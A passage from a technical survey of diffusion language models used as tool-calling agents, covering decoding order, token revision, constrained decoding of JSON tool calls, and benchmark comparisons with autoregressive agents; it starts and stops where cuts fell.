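In this example the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. This problem doesn't affect tokens next to existing text, so the decoder tends to extend what it has already written.

Decoding tokens close to those already filled in can be the right choice. Zhou and colleagues filled in parts of the correct output before LLaDA began decoding. On GSM8K, correct opening lines of reasoning raised accuracy from 37.2 per cent to as much as 67.4. The same number of correct tokens scattered at random lowered it to below 20 per cent. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, keywords that laid out the program's structure led to scores up to 14.4 points higher than random tokens did. Continuous text seems to help with mathematics, and an outline seems to help with programs.

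Clustering can also spread mistakes. Kim and No trained models to label the open cells of a maze as on or off the path from start to finish. A cell next to a wrong cell was wrong 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 12 to 15 per cent expected if errors were independent. The wrong cells formed unbroken stretches, as if the model had extended its first mistake along the corridor.

P-ReAct's tags mark roughly where the call belongs. But once part of the call is filled in, the blanks beside it should become easier to predict, so clustering and the bias will probably both lead the decoder to finish the call quickly.

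### Can the model take an early mistake back?

Under the standard rule, a token stays once it is committed. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RemeDi, a version of LLaDA trained to revise committed tokens. A second part of the network scores every position in each round, including those already filled. The decoder keeps the positions with the highest scores and masks the rest, so a committed token with a low score can be masked again. In one example, RemeDi wrote "making" and later changed it to "developing", once "tests and estimators" had been filled in after it.

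The team trained the scores on correct texts with some tokens masked and others replaced by random ones. The target was 1 for an untouched token, 0 for a replaced one, and, for a masked one, the probability the model gave the correct token. The team then used reinforcement learning on complete responses.

RemeDi scored 89.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 78.3 for LLaDA, but extra training accounts for much of the difference. When Huang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it scored only 0.5 points higher on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH-500, 1.8 on HumanEval and 0.6 on MBPP. The training errors were also random words, which are easier to spot than a plausible but wrong date in a tool call.

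Other methods need no training. WINO predicts each filled token again from its surroundings and masks it again if its new probability is too low. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared WINO and two similar methods with a decoder that fills every position above a confidence threshold and never revises. At each method's best setting, with blocks of 32 tokens, WINO averaged about 0.4 points higher than that decoder on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, and the other two did no better overall.

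With blocks of 128, WINO gained about 1.3 and 1.5 points. But it was less accurate than the plain decoder with blocks of 32, and it took up to 1.7 times as long as the plain decoder at the same threshold. Shortening the blocks would work better, but that isn't always possible for a tool-first agent, which needs the call and the reasoning in the same block.

WINO's check works roughly as intended, since its probabilities closely match those from hiding each token individually. But when the check reopens a blank, the model usually fills it with the same token. The researchers conclude that useful revision may require changing how the model is trained.

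### The case for confidence

Choosing the order by confidence works well when the easy positions are also the ones that can already be worked out. In Sudoku, a cell is easy when its row, column and box already rule out the other digits, and filling it makes other cells easier. PUMA training, which did badly on long carries, raised the share of correct Sudoku cells from 62.9 to 75.3 per cent, and from 35.7 to 60.9 per cent on the hardest 1 per cent of puzzles.

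There is also a mathematical result in favour of confidence, though it covers less than the name suggests. Cai and Li analyse a decoder that goes through the blanks in random order and adds up the entropies of its predictions. It ends the pass when the total exceeds a threshold. Let L be the length of the canvas, H the entropy of the text and ε the tolerated error, measured as the divergence between the true distribution of texts and the decoder's. The expected number of passes is then at most

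4 · (H/ε + 1) · (log₂ L + 1) + 1

The number of passes therefore depends mainly on how predictable the text is, and only slightly on its length. On a canvas of 256 positions, the bound is 36 · (H/ε + 1) + 1. It guarantees fewer than 256 passes only if H is less than about six times ε, although actual runs may need far fewer passes than the bound.

The proof assumes perfect predictions and uses confidence only to decide how many tokens to commit per pass. Cai and Li show that filling the lowest-entropy positions first can produce an error proportional to the entropy of the whole text, even with perfect predictions. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the usual practice of filling the most confident positions first. It also doesn't help P-ReAct, which commits one token per pass.

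A more practical defence is to start from confidence and learn when to depart from it. CORD, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, scores each blank as

score = margin + a · (place on the canvas) + b · (distance from the nearest filled position) + c · (whether there is filled text on both sides)

with each quantity rescaled so that they are comparable. A small network reads the prompt and sets how a, b and c will change as the canvas fills. It learns from whether the finished response is correct, and the language model itself stays the same.

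Averaged over three models and five benchmarks, CORD solved 50.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.6 per cent for top probability. The margin, which is CORD's starting point, is a fairer comparison and averaged 33.8 per cent. CORD chose a position other than the one with the best confidence score in 45.5 per cent of steps on GSM8K and 64.6 per cent on MBPP.

CORD improves only slightly on decoding in blocks in mathematics, but much more on Sudoku. LLaDA-8B scored 76.8 per cent on GSM8K when it filled the canvas in blocks and 78.2 with CORD. On Sudoku, the scores were 0.3 per cent with blocks and 36.1 with CORD. *Scheduling Thoughts* also learns the order without changing the main model, using the model's own likelihood as feedback. It reports better results than common fixed rules on Sudoku, mathematics and programming.

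### What does a constant bias do to an uncertain argument?

P-ReAct adds the same constant to the confidence of every position in the call. Within the call, the model still writes field names before values it is unsure of, but it can now write those values before the reasoning. Suppose an airline agent has to refund a $240 fare less a 15 per cent fee, which comes to $204. Before writing any reasoning, the model might have the following made-up confidences.

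| Next token | Confidence | Score with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The field name "amount" | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| The booking reference, copied from the conversation | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| The amount itself, with 240 as the top guess | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| The first word of the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Without the bias, the decoder writes the field name and the booking reference, then starts on the reasoning. Once it has calculated a fee of $36 there, its top guess for the amount may well be 204. With the bias, it commits to 240 as the amount before writing any of the reasoning.

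This is an inference from how the rule works, not a measured effect. Waiting also protects the call less reliably than the example suggests. The wrong digits in the addition test had probabilities close to 1, so a decoder would have committed them early with or without a bias. Diffusion models often commit answers early anyway, and in the fact-checking experiment a long delay made LLaDA's verdicts worse. The bias should do the most harm when an argument in the call has moderate confidence and the reasoning would have corrected it.

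CORD's results suggest that a constant correction can work very well if it is tuned for accuracy on the task at hand. With a, b and c fixed at the best values for each kind of task, the average was 50.0 per cent, only half a point below the full method. P-ReAct's bias is instead meant to get the call written early, and it applies the same 0.5 to a copied booking reference as to a calculated refund.

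A direct test would run one trained agent with several biases between 0 and 1 and count the wrong arguments. It should count errors in values copied from the conversation separately from errors in values the model has to work out. If the inference is right, a larger bias would mainly increase errors in the second group.

The decoder could also apply the bias only where confidence is already above, say, 0.7. In the refund example, it would fill in the field name and the booking reference immediately and leave the amount blank until it had written more of the reasoning. The agent would send the call later and save less time, and the decoder would still make mistakes where its confidence was high.

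### Revision after the call has gone

Revision changes only the canvas, so it can't recall a refund request that the agent has already sent. The agent could revise the call just before sending it, but the reasoning is still blank at that point, so a method such as WINO can compare the amount only with the conversation and the rest of the call. The conversation gives $240 as the fare, and nothing on the canvas yet shows that a fee applies.

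Kim and No found that, on the hardest sums, revision helped much more after the answer was finished than during generation. Their PUMA model got 90.1 per cent of these sums right without revision and at most 95.1 per cent when it could revise during generation. Rechecking each digit against the rest of the finished answer raised accuracy to 99.9 per cent. On mazes, rechecking raised accuracy only from 67.5 to 68.5 per cent, probably because wrong cells make one another look correct.

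A tool-first agent that used this kind of check on a refund would have to hold the call until the reasoning was complete, so writing the call first would save no time.

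## How can a tool call be kept well formed when its tokens arrive out of order?

A program can run a tool call only if it can parse the call. A missing quotation mark or a field the tool doesn't have makes the call useless, even if the model chose the right tool. Constrained decoding prevents such errors in autoregressive models, but the usual method depends on left-to-right order.

### Ruling out the wrong next token

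A schema lists the available tools, the fields each one takes and the type of each value. Before an autoregressive model writes each token of a call, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a call that fits the schema, and the decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero. After `{"name": "`, for example, only tokens that begin the name of a real tool remain. The model therefore can't write an invalid call unless it runs out of space before finishing the call.

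The parser needs a complete text up to the place where the next token goes. A diffusion model's text has gaps, and the model may fill several of them at once. Suppose an agent has a tool called `weather`, which takes a `city`, and a tool called `time`, which takes a `zone`. The model has finished a call except for two blanks:

`{"name": "▢", "arguments": {"▢": "Paris"}}`

For the first blank, the model gives `weather` a probability of 0.55 and `time` 0.45. For the second, it gives `zone` 0.60 and `city` 0.40. Each of these words is valid in its place, because some valid call contains it. The network predicts the blanks separately, so the probability of each pair is a product:

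| First blank | Second blank | Probability | Fits the schema? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weather` | `zone` | 0.33 | No |
| `time` | `zone` | 0.27 | Yes |
| `weather` | `city` | 0.22 | Yes |
| `time` | `city` | 0.18 | No |

The top choice for each blank gives `weather` with `zone`, which is invalid.

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tests an adaptation of the left-to-right method that goes through each block and removes the tokens the schema rules out at each position. This helped models without instruction training. But among instruction-tuned models, the share of outputs that fitted the schema fell from 85 to 30 per cent for Dream and from 87 to 78 per cent for LLaDA.

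### Can the gaps still be filled?

One alternative is to let the model propose a token at any position and reject the token if no valid text could contain it there. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) does this for any format that a context-free grammar can describe. Such a grammar is a set of rules for building text whose parts can be nested, such as JSON objects that contain other objects.

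After each proposal, the method describes every text that contains the pieces written so far, in the right order, with anything in the gaps. It then checks whether any of these texts obeys the grammar. In the example, the decoder would accept `weather`, since `city` could still follow. If the model then proposed `zone`, the decoder would reject it and draw another proposal. After 100 rejections, it stops using the model's proposals and fills the gaps with random text that fits the grammar.

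This makes every output valid unless the check runs out of time, and it never interferes with an output that would have been valid anyway. The median delay was only 0.1 seconds, although the computation needed for checking can grow with the cube of the number of states needed to describe the partial text. Mündler and colleagues tested extracting information into JSON, but not tool calls. Validity rose from between 23 and 78 per cent to 100 per cent for all four models. The share of correct answers rose much less, from 43.1 to 49.3 per cent for LLaDA and from 7.4 to 14.4 per cent for Dream. In the team's development tests, tasks that needed more than 50 new draws had a correct result only 0.7 per cent of the time.

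The check also ignores the size of the gaps. It treats one blank as room for any amount of text, so it can accept a token that leaves too little space to finish. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, show a C++ program with a single blank left where the code still needed a variable name, a closing bracket and a semicolon. Their own method, LAVE, uses the predictions that a diffusion model makes for all the blanks in each pass:

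1. The model proposes a token for one blank.
2. The decoder takes the text up to the right-most filled position and fills the remaining blanks in it by sampling from the model's current predictions. It does this ten times.
3. An ordinary left-to-right parser checks the ten versions. If at least one could continue into a valid text, the decoder accepts the proposed token.
4. After five failures in a row, the decoder copies the last version that passed onto the canvas and continues from there.

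Every accepted token therefore leaves at least one way to finish, if the maximum length allows it. But LAVE can reject a usable token when all ten samples are invalid. In a trial on C++ programs with about a fifth of the tokens hidden, ten samples included a valid version 98.1 per cent of the time for Dream and 97.3 per cent for LLaDA. A tool call has a much larger share of blanks in its first few rounds, so ten samples may not be enough.

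For formats with simple grammars, the extra work per accepted token grows with the number of attempts, the number of samples and the length of the text. On the JSON extraction tasks, LAVE took on average 3 per cent longer than unconstrained decoding. It raised the share of valid outputs from LLaDA from 85.4 to 99.5 per cent and the model's accuracy from 46.9 to 55.0 per cent.

### Choosing all the tokens together

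Checking can show that a valid completion exists, but not how probable it is. Two other methods use a finite automaton to compute the probabilities of whole valid texts. The automaton has a fixed set of states, changes state as it reads each token, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state.

For the two blanks in the example, the automaton needs four states: a start, one for having read `weather`, one for having read `time`, and an approved end. From the `weather` state, only `city` leads to the end, and from the `time` state, only `zone` does.

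DINGO uses the automaton to find the most probable valid text. It moves through the positions from left to right and remembers only the best route to each state. In the example, it picks `time` and `zone`, with a probability of 0.27. Its running cost is proportional to

d · Q · (Q + V)

where d is the length of the block, Q the number of states and V the size of the vocabulary. On the JSON task that defeated the left-to-right method, all outputs fitted the schema for all four models. This added at most 0.15 seconds to runs of five to seven seconds, not counting the time to build the automaton beforehand. The result is the most probable only within one block and one set of predictions.

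Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, extended this to random sampling, so that each valid text comes up in proportion to its probability. The calculation first runs backwards. From the `weather` state, the chance of reaching a valid end is 0.40, the probability of `city`. From the `time` state it is 0.60. The decoder multiplies each first word's own probability by its chance of a valid end:

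`weather`: 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22

`time`: 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27

It then draws `time` with probability 0.27 ÷ 0.49, or 55 per cent, and `weather` with probability 45 per cent. This choice determines the second word. The decoder commits as many of these tokens as its schedule allows and repeats the calculation after the next pass.

The method guarantees valid output if an automaton can express the constraint. Dang and Ermon tested it on the BFCL benchmark with calls in JSON and in a Python-like format, such as `get_weather(location="NYC")`. The table gives the percentage of correct calls on the "live" part of the benchmark, which comes from users' own queries.

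| Format and decoding | Dream, unconstrained | Dream, constrained | LLaDA, unconstrained | LLaDA, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, most likely tokens | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| JSON, random sampling | 22.3 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 63.3 |
| Python, most likely tokens | 22.4 | 69.7 | 50.3 | 64.0 |
| Python, random sampling | 2.8 | 67.8 | 46.8 | 63.0 |

Dream's accuracy in the Python format collapses without constraints and almost fully recovers with them. Evidently, it often selected the right function but formatted the call incorrectly.

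The constraint also improves the decoding order. Dream scored 61.5 per cent in the Python format when the decoder filtered out invalid calls but still ranked positions by the model's original confidence. The score rose to 69.7 per cent when the decoder ranked positions by the probabilities that remained after filtering.

Processing the positions one at a time increased the time per call from 24 to 52 seconds. A second version of the algorithm repeatedly splits the text in half and processes the halves in parallel, so 256 tokens need about eight rounds of calculation instead of 256. This version increased the time per call by only 4 per cent.

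### Exact at each step, biased over the whole run

The samples are exact only for the predictions of a single pass, as Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026), in *Twist, Don't Tilt*, prove. Suppose the decoder commits the tool's name in one pass and the field in the next. It has chosen the name using the probabilities 0.40 for `city` and 0.60 for `zone`, which the model gave before it could see any name. With `weather` on the canvas, the model might give `city` 0.95, and with `time` on the canvas, it might give `zone` 0.90. If the model ran without constraints and the program simply threw away invalid calls, the weights would be

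`weather`: 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52

`time`: 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41

and 56 per cent of the surviving calls would use `weather`. The constrained decoder uses it in only 45 per cent. Every call is valid in both cases, but the constraint has changed which tool the agent prefers.

Thimmaiah and colleagues propose a correction called TWISTER, which runs several drafts in parallel. After each pass, it reweights each draft by how much the new predictions have changed its chance of a valid ending, then replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. This requires extra computation because the network has to process every draft.

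### Fields in any order

JSON allows an object's fields to appear in any order, and an automaton that accepts every order has to track which required fields the model has already written. With k required fields there are 2ᵏ possible combinations, so ten fields need at least 1,024 states and twenty need over a million. DINGO and the method of Dang and Ermon avoid this by fixing the order, but that rules out valid calls to which the model may assign higher probability.

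*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) keeps the record of written fields out of the automaton. Before decoding, its compiler works out what each token does at each place in the grammar, and leaves a gap in the instructions wherever the effect depends on earlier text. For example, if a token consists of two closing braces, the first closes an inner object, and the second can close the outer object only if that object already has all its required fields. The compiled instructions are to close the inner object, return to the outer one, check its fields and then read the second brace. During decoding, the program supplies the actual list of fields to determine whether the token is allowed.

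The compiler also groups tokens that have the same effect, such as the thousands of ordinary words that can appear inside a string. Much of the remaining work runs on the CPU while the GPU computes the model's next predictions. The result is the same as if the program had built the full automaton, so DConstrain can find the most probable valid text or sample valid text in proportion to its probability.

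Cao and colleagues ran 2,495 BFCL cases on DiffusionGemma and on LLaDA2.2, a recent member of the LLaDA family. They adapted and optimised the earlier methods for these models. The table shows the results when fields can appear in any order. A case counts as a failure if the method could not process its schema, and the speeds cover only completed cases.

| Method | DiffusionGemma: valid | Correct | Tokens per second | LLaDA2.2: valid | Correct | Tokens per second |
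|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.3% | 76.6% | 168 | 95.0% | 80.7% | 736 |
| LAVE | 96.5% | 79.2% | 10 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 314 |
| DINGO | 85.8% | 69.9% | 3 | 71.3% | 59.3% | 42 |
| DConstrain | 100% | 81.6% | 104 | 100% | 81.6% | 387 |

DConstrain is the only method here that made every call valid, and it was the most accurate on both models, but it reduced DiffusionGemma's speed by 38 per cent and LLaDA2.2's by 47 per cent. LAVE had barely slowed generation in its own tests, but it made DiffusionGemma about 18 times slower. LAVE's tests used older models that committed two tokens per pass, while DiffusionGemma produces about eight, and tokens chosen separately clash more often when there are more of them.

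When Cao and colleagues fixed the order of the fields, DConstrain's accuracy fell to 72.7 per cent on LLaDA2.2 and to 37.3 per cent on DiffusionGemma, although every call was still valid. LAVE did equally badly on DiffusionGemma under the fixed order, so the order probably caused the drop. Dream and the original LLaDA improved with fixed-order constraints, so whether a fixed order does harm depends on the model.

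### Writing the skeleton in advance

A simpler approach is to write the fixed parts of the call on the canvas before decoding starts and leave only the values blank. P-ReAct pre-fills the tags around a call. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) pre-fills the whole JSON structure, including braces, quotation marks and field names. This needs no parser during decoding, and the model doesn't use any passes on punctuation.

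The skeleton has to match the format the model learned. DiffusionGemma, for example, writes a function's name followed by its arguments in braces, between two special markers, rather than a plain JSON object, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The field names depend on the tool, so the agent has to choose the tool before laying out the skeleton. A skeleton also fixes the order of the fields, which could be a serious drawback for a model like DiffusionGemma.

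The main difficulty is guessing how many tokens each value needs. "Paris" may need one and "San Francisco International Airport" several. Too few blanks cut the value short, and with too many the model tends to invent something to fill them.

Xiong and colleagues tested this by having LLaDA extract seven facts, such as birthplace and occupation, from short biographies. When the prompt only described the JSON format, 40 per cent of the fields contained information that the biography didn't support. With a skeleton, the figure rose to 46 per cent. They then told the model to write "null" where a fact was missing, which also let it fill surplus blanks without inventing information, and the figure fell to 33 per cent.

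This version produced valid JSON 99.7 per cent of the time with 16 decoding steps, against 64.6 per cent for prompting alone. But its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that were right with the share of right facts it found, was 0.13 out of 1. Masks that can split in two, like those in the DiffuPlan search agent, would address the length problem more directly, but they would also move the fixed text along the canvas.

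### A valid call can still be the wrong one

A well-formed tool call can still be wrong. A schema can require a refund to be a number, but it will accept 204 when the correct amount is 240. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, a well-formed call to `time` is still a mistake. On a set of mathematics problems with symbolic answers, DINGO made every output from the four models tested parse, but only 23 to 36 per cent were correct.

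Constraints can also turn obvious failures into hidden ones. The BFCL results allow an estimate of how often this happens, assuming that no call that broke the schema was counted as correct. The table divides all 2,495 cases into three groups.

| Model and method | Malformed | Well formed but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, unconstrained | 9.7% | 13.8% | 76.6% |
| DiffusionGemma, DConstrain | 0% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
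| LLaDA2.2, unconstrained | 5.1% | 14.3% | 80.7% |
| LLaDA2.2, DConstrain | 0% | 18.4% | 81.6% |

On net, about half of DiffusionGemma's malformed calls became correct, and the other half became well-formed but wrong. For LLaDA2.2, about four fifths became well-formed but wrong. A program can detect a malformed call and ask the model to try again, but it will run a well-formed call even if it is wrong.

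A stricter schema can catch some of these errors. Dang and Ermon had models reach a target number by arithmetic, with a constraint that required each step to be calculated correctly and the last one to hit the target. Accuracy rose from about 54 to 100 per cent because the constraint ruled out every wrong answer. An airline could build a schema that accepts only booking references from the customer's own account, but it couldn't restrict the refund to the right amount without already knowing that amount.

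Forcing validity also changes the confidence scores that a decoder or a developer might use as a warning. In the `weather` and `time` example, the model originally gave `city` a probability of 0.40. Once `weather` is on the canvas, `city` is the only valid choice, so its probability under the constraint is 1, and a rule that delays uncertain arguments would not delay it. Methods that check one token at a time can also make an unlikely output more common while making it look certain. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a format allows only "aa" and "bb", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.9 in each position. Sampling the two letters jointly produces "bb" about 1 per cent of the time. Sampling the first letter and then taking whatever fits produces it 10 per cent of the time, and the second "b" looks certain.

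The exact methods calculate the total probability of all valid calls before the constraint applies, which could serve as a warning. In the example it is 0.49, so the model gave slightly more probability to invalid calls than to valid ones. An agent could log this figure and ask for confirmation when it is low. It would need careful calibration, because the figure can also be low when the model is unfamiliar with the format, as Dream was with Python-style calls. It also wouldn't catch a wrong refund amount, because 240 and 204 are both valid.

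## How reliable are diffusion agents compared with autoregressive ones?

In some published comparisons, diffusion agents fail every multi-turn task, while in others they beat autoregressive agents by about 20 percentage points. The studies differ in how much tool training the models had, which autoregressive model was used for comparison, and what the tasks required. Most also keep the reasoning before the tool call, so they compare the two kinds of model but don't test the effect of writing the call first.

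### Models without tool training

In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four diffusion models as agents without training them for agent tasks: LLaDA-8B; Dream-7B; Fast-dLLM v2, a block diffusion model adapted from Qwen2.5; and dLLM-Var, a version of LLaDA that can keep adding blocks until it finishes. They compared these with two autoregressive models, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and Ministral-8B.

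The tool-calling test used 758 examples from version 3 of the BFCL benchmark. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Model | Single turn, non-live | Single turn, live | Multi-turn | No call needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 57.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 49.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| dLLM-Var | 35.0 | 34.1 | 0 | 63.0 | 28.0 |
| LLaDA-8B | 23.0 | 11.6 | 0 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
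| Fast-dLLM v2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 | 15.0 |
| Dream-7B | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 77.0 | 13.6 |

No diffusion model completed any of the 200 multi-turn tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 25 and Ministral-8B completed 8, so these tasks were hard for every model of this size.

The overall scores make the weakest models look better than they are. On some questions the right response is to make no call, and Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99 per cent on those because the benchmark counted its many broken calls as declining to act. It got almost nothing else right, so nearly all of its overall score of 15.0 must come from those questions.

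Malformed JSON and wrong arguments were the main errors for both kinds of model. The diffusion models produced malformed JSON more often, except for LLaDA, which more often left out an argument or its value.

Lu and colleagues also ran the models in three simulated environments, with tasks such as finding a bowl and examining it under a desk lamp. Qwen3-8B completed 45.0 per cent of these tasks on average, LLaDA 7.5 per cent and the other diffusion models between 1.8 and 3.2 per cent. The diffusion agents often fell into retry loops, repeating the same action three or more times in a row.

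The researchers attribute the failures to parallel decoding, which they think weakens the dependence of each decision on earlier ones. But they didn't vary the number of tokens per pass or train the models on agent tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of the decoding method from the effect of missing training. They acknowledge that training might remove some of the failures. The 18-point gap between the two autoregressive models also shows how far scores can differ within one architecture.

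### The same models with a different format

Dang and Ermon tested the same two models, LLaDA and Dream, on live BFCL questions. Even without constraints or extra training, Dream scored 63.9 per cent and LLaDA 59.6 with calls in JSON and the most likely token chosen at each position. These scores are much higher than those Lu and colleagues reported, which were 1.5 per cent for Dream and 11.6 for LLaDA.

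The call format probably explains much of the difference for Dream. Lu and colleagues used BFCL's prompt unchanged, and the sample calls in their paper are in a Python-like format. Dream scored only 22.4 per cent when Dang and Ermon tested it in a similar format, mostly because of formatting errors.

LLaDA still scored about 50 per cent in the Python-like format, so something else must have lowered its score in the tests by Lu and colleagues. One possibility is Fast-dLLM, the software they used to speed up both models, which fills several positions per pass and reuses older intermediate results as an approximation. Another is that the two teams used different samples of questions. Whatever the cause, a score of 1.5 per cent is weak evidence of how well Dream can choose a tool.

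### Diffusion models as helpers

Lu and colleagues then built DiffuAgent, a framework in which an autoregressive model runs the main loop and a second model does one job. For tool calling, the second model can be a selector, which shortens the list of available tools before each call, or an editor, which repairs the format of a finished call. The table shows the percentage of multi-turn BFCL tasks solved when Qwen3-8B ran the loop. Without a second model, Qwen3-8B solved 12.5 per cent.

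| Helper | As selector | As editor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| Dream-7B | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| dLLM-Var | 11.5 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that diffusion models are effective at selecting tools, but none of them improved Qwen3-8B's score by more than half a point. The weaker Ministral-8B benefited more. It solved 4.0 per cent of the tasks alone and 12.0 per cent when LLaDA chose the tools, which is almost as many as the 13.5 per cent it solved when it chose them itself in a separate step. LLaDA was also as good an editor as Qwen3-8B. However, every task failed when the calls were edited by dLLM-Var, the best of the four diffusion models at writing them.

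The case for diffusion models is stronger for memory. In the simulated environments, a helper model summarised the agent's history every five steps, and the agent saw only the summary and its most recent steps. Qwen3-8B completed 28.4 per cent of tasks without summaries, 34.9 per cent with its own summaries and 40.5 per cent with LLaDA's, not far below the 45.0 per cent it completed with the full history. A summary can still be useful with small errors in wording that would make a tool call fail.

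Lu and colleagues also asked helpers to decide when an agent was stuck and should give up. The autoregressive helpers saved more steps but often stopped agents that were still making progress, while the diffusion helpers were more cautious about stopping them.

### Training both kinds on the same transcripts

*DLLM Agent* (Zhen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models from Huawei's openPangu family, one autoregressive and one diffusion. Both trained for five epochs on identical transcripts and ran in the same research system, DeepDiver-v2, where a planner assigns subtasks to agents that search and write. The test was 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a set of hard web-research questions in Chinese, with a limit of 15 rounds per question.

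| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Rounds per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Questions with at least one unreadable call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Calibration error | 59% | 66% |

The diffusion agent was over 30 per cent faster from start to finish. It used 12 per cent fewer rounds, so each round must have taken about a fifth less time. The saving in rounds is hard to interpret because the autoregressive agent averaged 14.8 rounds with a limit of 15. It must have reached or come close to that limit on nearly every question, and a different limit could have changed the comparison.

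The rates of unreadable calls correspond to about seven of the 110 questions for the diffusion agent and two for the autoregressive one. This difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the formatting errors that Lu and colleagues found. An agent can still answer a question after a bad call, because it can try again in the next round. Constrained decoding, which neither agent appears to have used, could prevent most of these errors.

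Calibration error measures the gap between an agent's stated confidence in its final answers and how often they are right. The diffusion agent got 15.5 per cent of answers right and had a calibration error of 66 points, so its average stated confidence was probably about 80 per cent. The autoregressive agent was almost as overconfident, so neither agent's stated confidence would help much in deciding which answers a person should check.

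Zhen and colleagues also adapted the diffusion training to multi-turn conversations. Ordinary masking can hide parts of the earlier conversation, but a working agent always sees its full history. They therefore masked only the next action and stopped its tokens from attending to later context. Leaving out either change lowered accuracy from 15.5 to 14.5 per cent, a difference of one question.

### Which questions suit which agent?

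The agents were equally accurate but did not get all the same questions right. Zhen and colleagues divided the test into four types of question and reported percentages for each. Only one set of whole numbers fits those percentages and adds up to 110 questions with 17 correct answers per agent, so the counts can be reconstructed.

| Type of question | Questions | Autoregressive, correct | Diffusion, correct |
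|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of steps, each needing the last | 40 | 8 (20.0%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Several conditions to satisfy together | 25 | 3 (12.0%) | 6 (24.0%) |
| Scattered or conflicting evidence | 15 | 2 (13.3%) | 4 (26.7%) |
| Indirect or obscure wording | 30 | 4 (13.3%) | 3 (10.0%) |

In one chain question, the agent had to find the year a scientist was born, then the leader who took office in a neighbouring country that year, then that leader's teacher. A related question listed separate facts about the scientist, such as where he worked and what he helped to draft. The diffusion agent took six turns on this second question. The autoregressive agent took 18 because it kept choosing a candidate, finding a mismatch and going back.

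The team's explanation is that a diffusion model refines a whole action at once, so it can consider all the conditions before committing to a candidate. As evidence, they report explicit planning in 62 per cent of the diffusion agent's runs and 38 per cent of the autoregressive agent's. On questions that both agents got right, the diffusion agent averaged 2 corrections after finding a conflict, compared with 11 for the autoregressive agent. The explanation is plausible, but the differences between question types are only one to four questions each, and the two agents can have had at most 12 correct answers in common, so a larger test could easily reverse the pattern.

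The retry loops persisted after training in at least one published run. The agents had to find out where the best-known student of a folk song's singer came from. The diffusion agent identified the song and the singer, but then made repeated tool-call errors and looped until it reached its context limit. The autoregressive agent found the answer after 32 turns, well beyond the normal limit.

### A larger lead in chemistry

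The strongest result for diffusion comes from ChemDiffAgent, a chemistry agent that Liu and colleagues built on SDAR-8B. They trained SDAR-8B and Qwen3-8B, the autoregressive model it was converted from, on the same tool-use transcripts and with the same tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct final answer. The last column shows the results after a further round of preference training, which only the diffusion model received.

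| Tasks | Qwen3-8B, trained | SDAR-8B, trained | SDAR-8B, with preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 69.1 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| Two rounds of calls | 74.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Three to five rounds | 42.8 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| Six or seven rounds | 20.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| All multi-turn | 44.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 |

The "approximately 20%" improvement in the abstract means 19.9 percentage points on single-turn tasks and 18.3 on multi-turn tasks. The improvement varies greatly by task. SDAR-8B scored 98.3 per cent on predicting the product of a reaction, compared with 63.3 for Qwen3-8B, but the scores for improving a molecule's properties were 75.5 and 74.5.

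The multi-turn lead of SDAR-8B, a diffusion model, may come partly from stopping closer to when the task is done. On tasks that needed two rounds of calls, it used 2.18 rounds on average, while Qwen3-8B used 3.67. In the simulated environments, by contrast, the diffusion models were more prone to retry loops.

The comparison is unusually fair because the two models share an origin, but SDAR-8B had further training during its conversion, and the same number of epochs may suit one model better than the other. The team also built the benchmark, by adapting existing chemistry datasets and combining tools into longer tasks, so the lead still needs confirming on someone else's test. Before training on the transcripts, SDAR-8B scored 23.3 per cent on single-turn tasks and 11.2 per cent on multi-turn ones, so training made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

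Liu and colleagues also compare ChemDiffAgent with much larger models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 90.9 per cent on single-turn tasks and 72.8 per cent on multi-turn ones. ChemDiffAgent had trained on transcripts made for these kinds of task, while the larger models had only a general ReAct prompt. Some of the larger models' scores seem to reflect problems with the format or the tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 79.2 per cent on improving molecules but 0 on working out how to synthesise them.

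### The order in which ChemDiffAgent fills a call

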